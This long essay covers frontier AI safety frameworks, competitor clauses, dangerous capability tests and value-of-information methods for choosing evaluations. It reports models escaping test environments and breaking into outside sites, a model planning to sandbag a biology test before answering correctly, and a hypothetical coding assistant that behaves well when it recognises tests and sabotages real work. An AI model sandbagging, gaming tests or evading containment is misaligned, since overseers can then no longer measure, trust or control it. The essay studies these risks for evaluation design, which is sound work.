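A risk is plausible if OpenAI can trace a causal path from the model's abilities to the harm. It is measurable if the company can find or build tests that closely track those abilities. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is net new if people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using the tools available before frontier AI, for example in 2021. Finally, the harm must either be felt at once or have no feasible remedy.

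OpenAI has to test whether a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, because this risk meets all five criteria. The causal path is easy to trace because the model would supply the laboratory advice that the novice lacks. Testers can measure this with human uplift studies and cheaper sets of questions. An outbreak could kill thousands, and a novice with only a search engine would probably have failed in 2021. Health authorities can slow an epidemic but cannot reverse the deaths.

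Political persuasion is harder to classify. If a government used a model to hold millions of tailored conversations before an election, researchers could measure how far a conversation shifted someone's opinion, but showing that such shifts would lead to thousands of deaths would be much harder. Propaganda also worked long before 2021, and opponents can answer it. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria and dropped it from the framework in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported.

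Bias falls outside the framework for different reasons, however accurately it can be tested. Testing whether a model marks down job applicants from certain groups costs less than testing whether it can help with a pathogen. But if each victim lost $500 on average, the model would have to harm 400 million people to cause $200 billion in damage. The harm also isn't new, because recruiters discriminated before AI, and courts can order compensation for it.

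### Diffuse harms

The main objection to such a rule is that it leads companies to prioritize sudden, measurable catastrophes over harms that build up slowly or are hard to test. And if the measurability criterion keeps a risk off the list because nobody has a good test for it, the company has less reason to develop one.

OpenAI's first preparedness framework set a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could create content that convinces almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but argues that no response by society could cope with a model at that threshold. He also argues that the whole purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

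OpenAI replies that it deals with persuasion elsewhere, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion is also not among the framework's research categories, which cover risks that do not yet qualify for full tracking. Anthropic similarly leaves less extreme harms to its usage policy and its research on social impacts. Keeping the list of fully tracked risks short has a practical purpose. If every kind of harm could trigger the strictest procedures, the same few experts would have to test for all of them and would have less time for the most dangerous abilities.

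That reply works better for bias than for extreme persuasion. A company can correct a biased model after release and compensate the people it harmed, but it might not notice extreme manipulation until the damage was done. Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which shows that a developer can include the risk while the tests are immature. Companies that sell in the EU and follow the Code of Practice have to assess this risk anyway.

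A developer that leaves a risk out of its framework should at least name the team that tests for it and say whether that team can delay a launch. If it can't, even good tests may have no effect on the release.

### A threshold without a decisive test

Even risks on the list can be hard to measure. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

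The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

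On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects.

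Acting on expectations makes sense here because by the time a series of benchmark scores shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic admits in its filing that it noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Zinner reports that METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts that might help outsiders judge the later decision.

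Crossing the threshold adds to the company's list of evaluations. Anthropic plans to examine its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and to test whether its auditors would catch a badly behaved model. It also aims for its own testers to be better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. In the November filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

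### When a competitor moves first

Some frameworks let a company lower its requirements if a rival has already released something dangerous. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to do so if another laboratory released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

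Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards if its rivals do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

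Anthropic justifies this by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of its own, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their protections.

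Neither commitment covers a close race in which one company is careless. In that situation, keeping a promise to stop would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. Such a race is easy to imagine, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the commitments don't cover.

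Critics see the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Anthropic had faced a similar complaint before. In 2023, it promised to define the next level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the current level without defining those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

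Another critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the 2026 change among the decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes how chief executive Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53 and its delay of the Mythos model. Those decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety, but they don't replace a rule that outsiders could use to predict what it will do next time.

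The collective action argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company could leave the public no safer. But the developer decides for itself whether its rivals are careless, and it has strong commercial reasons to conclude that they are. If several companies adopt similar clauses, each can use another's release to justify its own. Anthropic's policy limits this a little by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The company must then also describe how the comparison affected its assessment.

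These clauses also change what a developer needs to test. A developer following a fixed rule has to find out whether its own model crosses a threshold and whether its safeguards work. If the rule has a competitor clause, the developer also needs evidence about other companies' models and protections. It can attack a rival's public product, but it can't easily test a rival's internal model or security, so it may have to rely on what the rival publishes.

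### Before training, internal use or release

Most misuse risks grow when the public gets access to a model, so it makes sense to finish testing for them before release. Risks from the model's own behaviour can start before then, as Marius Hobbhahn argues. For example, an agent that writes code for the company's researchers could influence the training of its successor.

Before training a new model, a developer can test the previous one, estimate how much the next will improve, and examine its planned training methods. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training, including whether staff could still monitor the resulting model. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally.

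Tests for internal use should focus on what the model will do with the access it is given. If staff plan to let it edit important code, alignment evaluations and tests of the monitoring system should come first. A study of whether it helps novices make a pathogen can usually wait if few people have access and the company can protect the model from theft. This order also helps when a developer has only ten days before launch, because the developer will already have done much of the alignment testing and can use those days for the final model and its public safeguards.

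The frameworks only partly reflect this. OpenAI's framework covers important internal agents, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes its attention to misalignment during internal use. But the commentary objects that the framework is not much of a commitment, because it generally does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the company's review before internal deployment. The company's policy requires only that Anthropic publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders may therefore not read about the risk until the model has been in use for a month or more.

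Testing more often does not always help. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It had also left some basic methods out of certain tests. The company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. A longer interval is riskier because a model can change a great deal in six months. A developer can reduce that risk by running light tests often and starting a full round early if the results jump.

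### When the test itself is dangerous

Until 2026, a bad AI evaluation could mislead people but was unlikely to hurt anyone. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and broke into outside sites, so far without serious consequences.

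The tests that reveal most about a model's dangerous abilities are often the most hazardous to run. Testers remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and a large token budget, and ask it to attack realistic targets. If the test environment has a gap, the model has everything it needs to cause harm outside it. Mougan and colleagues weigh the burden on the developer, but the calculation should also include the possible harm to outsiders, who never agreed to the test.

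Repeating a test adds to its hazard. Suppose each run of a cyber test has a 0.5% chance of letting the model reach an outside system. If the developer runs the test eight times on each of five snapshots, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in the 40 runs is about 18%. The extra runs make the score more reliable, but the developer should ask whether it needs that precision on every snapshot.

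A company can also put tests in a safer order. Staff can check the isolation of the test environment before they put a capable model in it, and run a few short attempts under close supervision before hundreds of long ones. They should gather evidence about whether the model stays within limits before running tests that give it powerful tools. Some risk remains, since a model may behave well in short attempts and badly in long ones.

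A developer should not skip a test just because running it is dangerous. If a model might break into real systems during a supervised evaluation, releasing it without that evaluation could put far more people at risk. But when two tests are about equally informative, the developer should choose the one that is easier to contain. If it cannot contain the only useful test, it should postpone both the test and the model's release.

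An incident during testing is also evidence about the model. Anthropic's cyber evaluations measured its models' ability to attack, but their most important result concerned how the models behaved. In September 2026, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents in those evaluations had made it less certain.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

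On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The company had already said in an October roadmap that policies on releasing dangerous models might need to also address the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

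Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and delayed full internal use of another model. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. A company can therefore choose to delay when no published rule requires it, but it can also end that delay at its own discretion.

The 14 days could give testers time with a finished model before it starts to influence its successor. But the announced rule restricts how Anthropic uses the model and does not require it to complete any particular test in that time. By AISI's estimates, two weeks is enough for standard tests but not for some of the most demanding ones. It is half the time that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for designing and running most evaluations.

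Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The longer wait would leave time for the slowest tests, but it would exceed the typical gap between a leading company's frontier releases, so the only developer to wait that long would risk falling behind. With only 14 days, Anthropic has to prepare its tests on earlier versions and start with the tests that could show that the model is unsafe to use in research.

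## Estimating what an evaluation is worth to a decision

A test that could reveal danger is worth running early only if the developer would act on the result. Decision theorists measure a test's usefulness by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the result before deciding. If a company would release its model whatever a test found, the test has no value for the release decision, however accurate it is. Such a test can still have high informational value in the sense of EU law, because it provides a lot of information about the risk.

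### The calculation

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the method for managers who can buy more evidence before they act. The manager lists the possible actions, states of the world and test results. For each result, she updates her probabilities for the states and finds the action with the best expected outcome. She then averages these expected outcomes, weighted by the probability of each result, and compares the average with the best expected outcome without the test.

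Ronald Howard illustrated the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966) with a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. A spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. If that bid is above the company's expected costs, the company can bid just below it and win. Otherwise it can stay out. The most it should pay the spy is its expected profit with this knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

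In symbols, let C(a, θ) be the cost of action a when the true state of the world is θ, and let E mean an average weighted by probability. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the worth of a test that never errs:

EVPI = minₐ E[C(a, θ)] − E[minₐ C(a, θ)]

Without the test, the decision maker must pick one action and accept its average cost. With it, she learns θ and picks the cheapest action for that state. Real tests give only a result z, which may mislead, so their worth is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

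EVSI = minₐ E[C(a, θ)] − Σ P(z) · minₐ E[C(a, θ) | z]

The sum covers every possible result, and the vertical bar means "given". A test is worth running if its EVSI exceeds its cost. EVSI never exceeds EVPI, so a developer can reject any test that costs more than the EVPI without knowing how accurate the test is.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the developer uses for harm and money. Safeguards that remove the danger would cause a loss of 40, mostly from delay and lost sales. Releasing the model without them has an expected loss of 50 (5% of 1,000), so with no further evidence the best choice is to add the safeguards.

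The developer could first run a test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance of an alarm is 13.5%, with 4 percentage points coming from dangerous models and 9.5 from safe ones.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of danger given the result | Expected cost of release | Cost of safeguards | Best choice |
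|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13.5% | 29.6% | 296 | 40 | Safeguards |
| No alarm | 86.5% | 1.2% | 11.6 | 40 | Release |

The developer pays 40 in 13.5% of cases and expects to lose 11.6 in the rest, for an average of 15.4. The test cuts the expected cost from 40 to 15.4, so it is worth 24.6. With a perfect test, the developer would pay for safeguards only when the model was dangerous, at an average cost of 2, so perfect information is worth 38. The same figure can be derived from what Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss, the difference in cost between the chosen action and the best one in hindsight. Safeguards waste 40 when the model is safe, which is 95% of the time, so the average loss is 38.

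All of the test's value here comes from letting the developer skip safeguards on models that probably don't need them. Without the test, the developer would apply safeguards to every model and nobody would be harmed. Using the test saves 34.6 on safeguards but adds an expected 10 in harm from the dangerous models it misses. The trade is worthwhile on these figures, but it makes the release slightly more dangerous, which might surprise a safety team.

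A bigger potential disaster does not always make a test more valuable. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, releasing the model after a clean result would still carry an expected harm of about 116, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the test found, and the test would be worth nothing. With the other figures in this example unchanged, the test has value only if the harm is between 135 and 3,460. Above 3,460, the developer needs a much more accurate test, or should spend the money on checking whether its safeguards work.

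### When others bear the harm

The example so far assumes that the developer pays for all the harm it causes. If it pays for only 10%, because victims cannot sue or cannot prove what happened, a dangerous release costs it 100. It then expects to lose 5 by releasing without safeguards, which is less than the 40 that safeguards cost, so it releases without them. Even after an alarm, it expects to lose only 29.6 and would do the same, so the test is worth nothing to it.

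If the company bears half the harm, then without a test it would again release, at an expected cost of 25. But an alarm now raises the expected cost of releasing to 148, more than the safeguards would cost. With the test, the company's expected cost falls to 10.4, so the test is worth 14.6 to it.

| Share of harm the company bears | Choice without the test | Choice after an alarm | Value of the test to the company | Fall in total cost to everyone |
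|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Release | Safeguards | 14.6 | 34.6 |
| 100% | Safeguards | Safeguards | 24.6 | 24.6 |

The company with half the liability will skip the test if it costs 20, even though running it would save 34.6 in total. This is the usual argument for subsidizing tests or requiring them by law. If the company bears only 10% of the liability, requiring the test achieves nothing by itself, because the company would run it and ignore the result. The public gains only if someone can also require safeguards after an alarm. The total expected cost then falls from 50 to 15.4.

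A better test would help the company with a 10% share only a little, because even perfect information would be worth only 3 to it. The company would pay for safeguards if it were certain that the model was dangerous, but not if its share were below 4%. The imperfect test starts to have value once the share passes 13.5%, and its value peaks at 26.6 when the share is 80%. At that share, releasing the model and adding safeguards have the same expected cost before testing, so the company gains the most from finding out which is right.

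Lawyers may worry that a bad result would make the company easier to sue. Suppose the company normally bears 10% of the harm but would bear 50% if it released the model after an alarm. It can avoid the higher liability by adding safeguards whenever the alarm sounds. Its expected cost is then 5.4 for the safeguards plus 1 for dangers the test misses, or 6.4 in total, compared with 5 if it never tests. The test is now worth −1.4 to the company even if it is free to run. But if the company does run it, the result changes the company's decision and lowers the total expected cost to everyone by 34.6. Basing liability on what a company knew therefore works well when testing is unavoidable, but it discourages companies from running optional tests.

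A company's share of the harm can include court damages, the loss of customers and staff, and its managers' concern for the victims. Nobody can measure this share precisely, and colleagues in the same company may disagree about it. A safety team that counts all the harm can value a test very differently from a finance team that counts only the company's losses, even if they agree on every fact about the test.

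### Sales trials and capability tests

The commercial aim fits the same formula. Suppose the developer could launch a coding product that would earn 20 if customers like it and lose 30 if they don't, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Launching would lose 5 on average, so without more evidence the developer wouldn't launch. A customer trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time would produce a good result half the time, and launching after a good result would earn 10 on average, so the trial is worth 5. A perfect trial would be worth 10.

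A company that bears 10% of the harm from its models would therefore pay up to 5 for the sales trial and nothing for the safety test. This can happen even if everyone at the company cares about safety, as long as they approve tests based on the effect on the company's own accounts.

A capability benchmark is valuable to research staff if it could change what they do next in training. If they are choosing between two mixtures of training data, a benchmark that compares the two could save them weeks of work on the worse one, but it is worth nothing to that decision if the schedule leaves no time to switch. Research staff who run a test every week out of habit could ask what they would have done differently after each of the last ten results.

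To compare these tests, the company has to express their costs and benefits in one unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking what a decision maker would give up to avoid a consequence that has no price. For example, a clinic director could decide how many extra cures would justify a new drug's side effects. Most companies can put a price on a week's delay this way, but they will find it much harder to put one on deaths, or to combine aims that different people care about.

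### Funding AI pilots

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) builds the calculation into a rule for companies deciding which AI projects to try out. Its prototype, PilotGate, first checks whether a pilot would be acceptably safe. It then compares the pilot's cost with the EVPI of the later decision to expand the project and with the EVSI of the pilot itself. If the EVSI is lower than the cost, the company should not fund the pilot unless it can name an independent reason for running it.

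Srivastava made up several cases to demonstrate the rule. In three of them, a company uses AI to handle customer refunds, with increasing autonomy.

| What the AI does | Cost of the live pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund the pilot |
| Issues each refund after staff approve it | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign the project first |
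| Issues refunds by itself, up to a limit | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Run a $15,000 trial without issuing refunds |

The approval project has the highest EVSI, $335,104, which is more than twice the cost of its pilot, but it still does not get funding. At the volume the company wants, the project would exceed the company's risk limit even if every control worked. No pilot result could therefore lead to approval, so the EVSI was calculated for a decision the company cannot make. AI developers can make the same mistake if they value a test as though they could delay a launch when they have already promised customers a date.

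The autonomous project fails more simply, because its pilot would cost more than perfect information is worth. The recommended alternative is a shadow run, in which the AI makes decisions on real cases but nobody carries them out. This measures errors and earns no money, so Srivastava puts its EVSI for the commercial decision at zero. It could show whether a live pilot would be safe enough, but the paper does not estimate what that knowledge is worth. This is a serious gap for applying the rule to frontier models, because dangerous-capability evaluations mostly provide that kind of knowledge.

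The live pilots in these examples are also unrealistically informative, with EVSI at 96% to 98% of EVPI. In another invented case from the same paper, testers try to get 59 unsafe actions past a control. Perfect information would be worth $1.14 million, but the 59 attempts would be worth about $365,000, roughly a third as much. A developer that budgets by EVPI alone could therefore overpay badly.

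### A role for each evaluation

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, reach a similar position without the formulas. Their paper grew out of a meeting of data scientists from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Netflix and Microsoft. They propose that every metric and evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making. One of their reasons is that each new evaluation makes the whole set of results harder to interpret, which would not show up in a count of computing hours.

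An evaluation can be useful even if a poor result wouldn't stop a launch. Chou and colleagues give the example of a test that exposes a coding agent's weakness at a particular debugging task. Developers can use the test to fix the weakness, but whether the weakness should delay the launch depends on how often users will run into it and how much damage it does. Other evaluations act as guardrails, where a rare but serious failure can be enough to stop a launch even if average quality has improved. Labelling the debugging test in advance as a repair tool would avoid a dispute about its role at launch.

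The authors disagreed about how to keep the number of evaluations under control. Some wanted better infrastructure for running and inspecting many of them. Others wanted to measure how closely each metric relates to the company's main goals, such as revenue and long-term user retention. The second approach resembles a value-of-information calculation, but if the goal is revenue, it would give a low score to any safety test that mostly benefits people outside the company.

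### Guessing the odds of a disaster

The obvious weakness of the release example is the 5% figure. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and experts who give such numbers disagree widely. Raiffa and Schlaifer warn that the decision whether to take a single sample, and how large to make it, always depends critically on the probabilities the decision-maker starts with.

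Their own example shows how bad the problem gets for rare events. Three people watch a process that can succeed or fail, and each starts with a different belief about its failure rate:

- One thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.
- Another is almost sure that the rate is very close to either 0 or 100%.
- The last gives a 49% chance that it never fails, a 49% chance that it always fails, and spreads the remaining 2% evenly over the rates in between.

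If 1,000 runs include 10 failures, all three will put the rate at about 1%. But if there are no failures, their formulas give expected rates of about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 25 million. A developer testing for rare disasters will usually see no failures in a long series of runs, a result that sceptics and optimists can interpret differently.

A decision often doesn't need an exact probability. In the release example, if the developer bears all the harm, the test has some value for any starting probability of danger between about 0.5% and 15.8%. Below that range, the developer should release the model even after an alarm, and above that range, the developer should add safeguards even after a clean result. If the test costs 5, it is worth running for any probability between 1.2% and 13.6%. Colleagues who estimate the probability at 2% and 10% can therefore agree to run the test without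 resolving their disagreement.

Varying one input at a time in this way, called sensitivity analysis, also shows a developer which numbers are worth estimating more precisely. Srivastava compares six ways of controlling unsafe refunds, and the one with the highest net value leaves an expected loss of $333,033 a year, above the company's limit of $300,000. That option exceeds the limit if each unsafe refund costs $200 or $300, but meets it if each costs $100. The company should therefore first find out what an unsafe refund costs.

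Some inputs are much easier to measure than others. Testers can estimate how well a control works by planting unsafe actions for it to catch. By Srivastava's calculation, if it catches 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of actions like those. Learning how often unsafe actions arise in real use takes far more data. If they make up 1% of traffic, testers need to watch 7,211 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones. A developer can therefore measure its test's accuracy fairly easily, but it may have to keep guessing about the underlying danger.

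Sensitivity analysis doesn't help if the range of reasonable guesses is too wide. If one expert puts the danger at 0.1% and another at 5%, the test is worth nothing by the first estimate and 24.6 by the second. The developer then has to choose which estimate to use, and it should publish that choice, because a developer that wanted to skip the test could justify doing so with the low estimate. Outsiders can still use the calculation to see which estimate they would have to accept to agree with its decision.

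Raiffa and Schlaifer think the decision maker should first pick out the reasonable contenders by intuition, then use formal analysis only where she believes it will be worth the effort. For a developer with ten days before a launch, that probably means writing out rough numbers only for the few expensive tests that compete for the same experts, and not for the cheap automated ones.

### Models that recognise a test

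The formula assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that developers can no longer rely on this. They cite a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, then the suspicion that this was a test of its ethics. It submitted correct answers.

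Kovařík and colleagues consider a company whose coding assistant might be secretly inclined to write insecure code. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. It gives the model 1,000 test tasks and will deploy it on 10,000 real ones only if it never sabotages a test.

If a misaligned model sabotaged a random 1% of all tasks, 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch it. Passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the model can tell tests from real work, it can behave perfectly in every test and sabotage all 10,000 real tasks. The company would see the same clean record from an aligned model and a misaligned one, so the tests would have no value for predicting the model's behavior. They could still show what the model can do, since it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

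More tests may not help even if the model can only occasionally tell tests from real work. If real work often contains an unmistakable sign, such as access to a system that no tester could imitate, a misaligned model can behave well until it sees one, and another 1,000 tests would not catch it. If instead the model mainly encounters signs of testing, its best chance to misbehave is when it sees none. Some tests will also lack those signs, so extra testing can expose it.

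If a dangerous model in the release example recognises half of all tests and behaves like a safe model in those, the test's detection rate falls from 80% to 45%, and its value falls from 24.6 to 7.8. Below a detection rate of about 29%, the test has no value, because a clean result no longer justifies skipping the safeguards.

A developer that doesn't notice the change is in a worse position. If dangerous models always recognise the test, they set off the alarm only 10% of the time, as safe models do. A developer that still believes the rate is 80% will release the model after a clean result, and its true expected cost will be 49. Without the test, it would have added safeguards at a cost of 40. Free information is guaranteed not to hurt a decision maker on average, apart from side effects such as liability, only if the decision maker has accurate beliefs about the test.

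Developers can respond by making tests more like real use, and by assuming a lower detection rate until they have evidence for a higher one. More realistic tests could also restrain the misaligned models they miss, a benefit that the basic formula leaves out. If the coding assistant cannot distinguish tests from real tasks at all, its best strategy in the simplest version of the model is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it will plant about 10 flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues caution against reading too much into these numbers, since a real model might find a kind of sabotage that testers can't recognise.

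### Learning, deterrence and public knowledge

People can also change their behaviour because they expect a test. In Srivastava's formula, someone who gains G from undetected abuse, pays a penalty C if caught and earns T by staying honest will cheat only if the chance of detection is below (G − T) / (G + C). With a gain of 2, a penalty of 3 and an honest income of 0.3, the threshold is 34%. Checks that catch 31% of abuse would therefore deter nobody in this position, while checks that catch 35% would deter everyone, even though each check would look almost equally informative. Likewise, teams that know their model will be tested for bias may take more care over the training data. The test may then find nothing, but it would be a mistake to cancel it for that reason.

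Other tests are valuable because the developer learns something it can use later. Chou and colleagues treat learning and launching as separate goals, and say that an experiment has learning value when it changes a relevant belief or informs a later action. Netflix runs some experiments on features it will not launch, whatever the result. An AI developer might similarly study how a small model learns to deceive, without intending to release that model, because the findings could change how the developer trains its next large one.

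Raiffa and Schlaifer concluded that when an experiment has no immediate decision attached, the decision comes later or belongs to someone else. They counted even accepting a theory and ending research on it as a decision. The value of a published safety test is therefore the sum of its value to everyone who might act on it, including regulators, customers and rival developers with similar models. The company that pays for the test receives only part of that value, so it will tend to run too few tests of this kind.

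Readers can use a result only if the report gives them enough information to update their own beliefs. Raiffa and Schlaifer call it "completely intolerable" to report results in a way that keeps readers from recovering the essential data. A system card that reports only that a model "passed" a sabotage test does not meet this standard. With the number of runs and failures, a sceptic and an optimist could each work out how much to change their view.

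Learning is also an easy way to justify a test, because almost any test teaches somebody something. A developer can guard against this by asking whoever proposes a test to name the belief or later decision it might change, then checking a few months afterwards whether it did. Someone proposing an exploratory test cannot fully answer that question. The formula requires a list of possible results, and testers run open-ended searches because they cannot write that list. The developer has to set aside time for such searches based on what earlier ones found.

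## Ranking evaluations when the aims pull apart

A developer may know roughly what each test is worth to its safety team, sales staff, lawyers and reputation, and still not know which tests to run, because the test that matters most for safety may do nothing for sales. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis study rules for making such choices. One of the field's main texts, *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993), describes how a confused decision maker can systematically work out what she prefers.

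The developer could add up weighted scores, put one aim ahead of all the others, set minimum requirements first, or discard only the plans that are worse on every aim. These rules can lead to very different tests, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Five tests and ten weeks

Suppose a developer has ten expert-weeks (one specialist working for one week) for testing before a launch, and five tests compete for that time. Each test has a score for each aim, from 0 (no use) to 10. These scores are invented, but a real developer could base them on estimates of how much each result would improve its decisions.

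| Test | Expert-weeks | Safety | Commercial | Legal | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: biology trial with human participants | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B: cyber range, a simulated network to attack | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| C: coding benchmark | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| D: safeguard test | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| E: bias audit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Running everything would take 17 weeks. Seven combinations fit into ten weeks and leave no room for another test.

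| Combination | Weeks | Safety | Commercial | Legal | Reputational | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB: biology, cyber | 10 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 41 |
| AD: biology, safeguards | 9 | 16 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 44 |
| ACE: biology, coding, bias | 10 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 51 |
| BCD: cyber, coding, safeguards | 9 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 61 |
| BCE: cyber, coding, bias | 8 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 17 | 52 |
| BDE: cyber, safeguards, bias | 9 | 16 | 9 | 17 | 18 | 60 |
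| CDE: coding, safeguards, bias | 7 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 55 |

If the developer gives all four aims equal weight, it will run BCD, which scores 61. If it looks only at safety, it will run AB, which scores 17 on safety. If it must run the biology trial and chooses the other tests by total score, it will run ACE, which scores 51. Every test appears in at least one of these plans, but none appears in all three.

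The plans differ because the rules differ on whether commercial points can make up for missing safety points. Under equal weights, each commercial point makes up for one missing safety point, while under a safety-only rule commercial points don't count. If the developer requires the biology trial, commercial points can make up for missing safety points only after that trial has its six weeks.

### Weighted scores

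The usual formula appears in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v is an option's score on an aim, w is that aim's weight, and V is the option's overall value. The weights add up to 1.

The best argument for weights is that a developer trades its aims against each other whether or not it writes the weights down. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. Written weights let colleagues see these trade-offs and object to them. A weighted sum also favors tests that serve several aims fairly well. The safeguard test is not the best for either safety or sales, but it has the highest total of the five, at 24.

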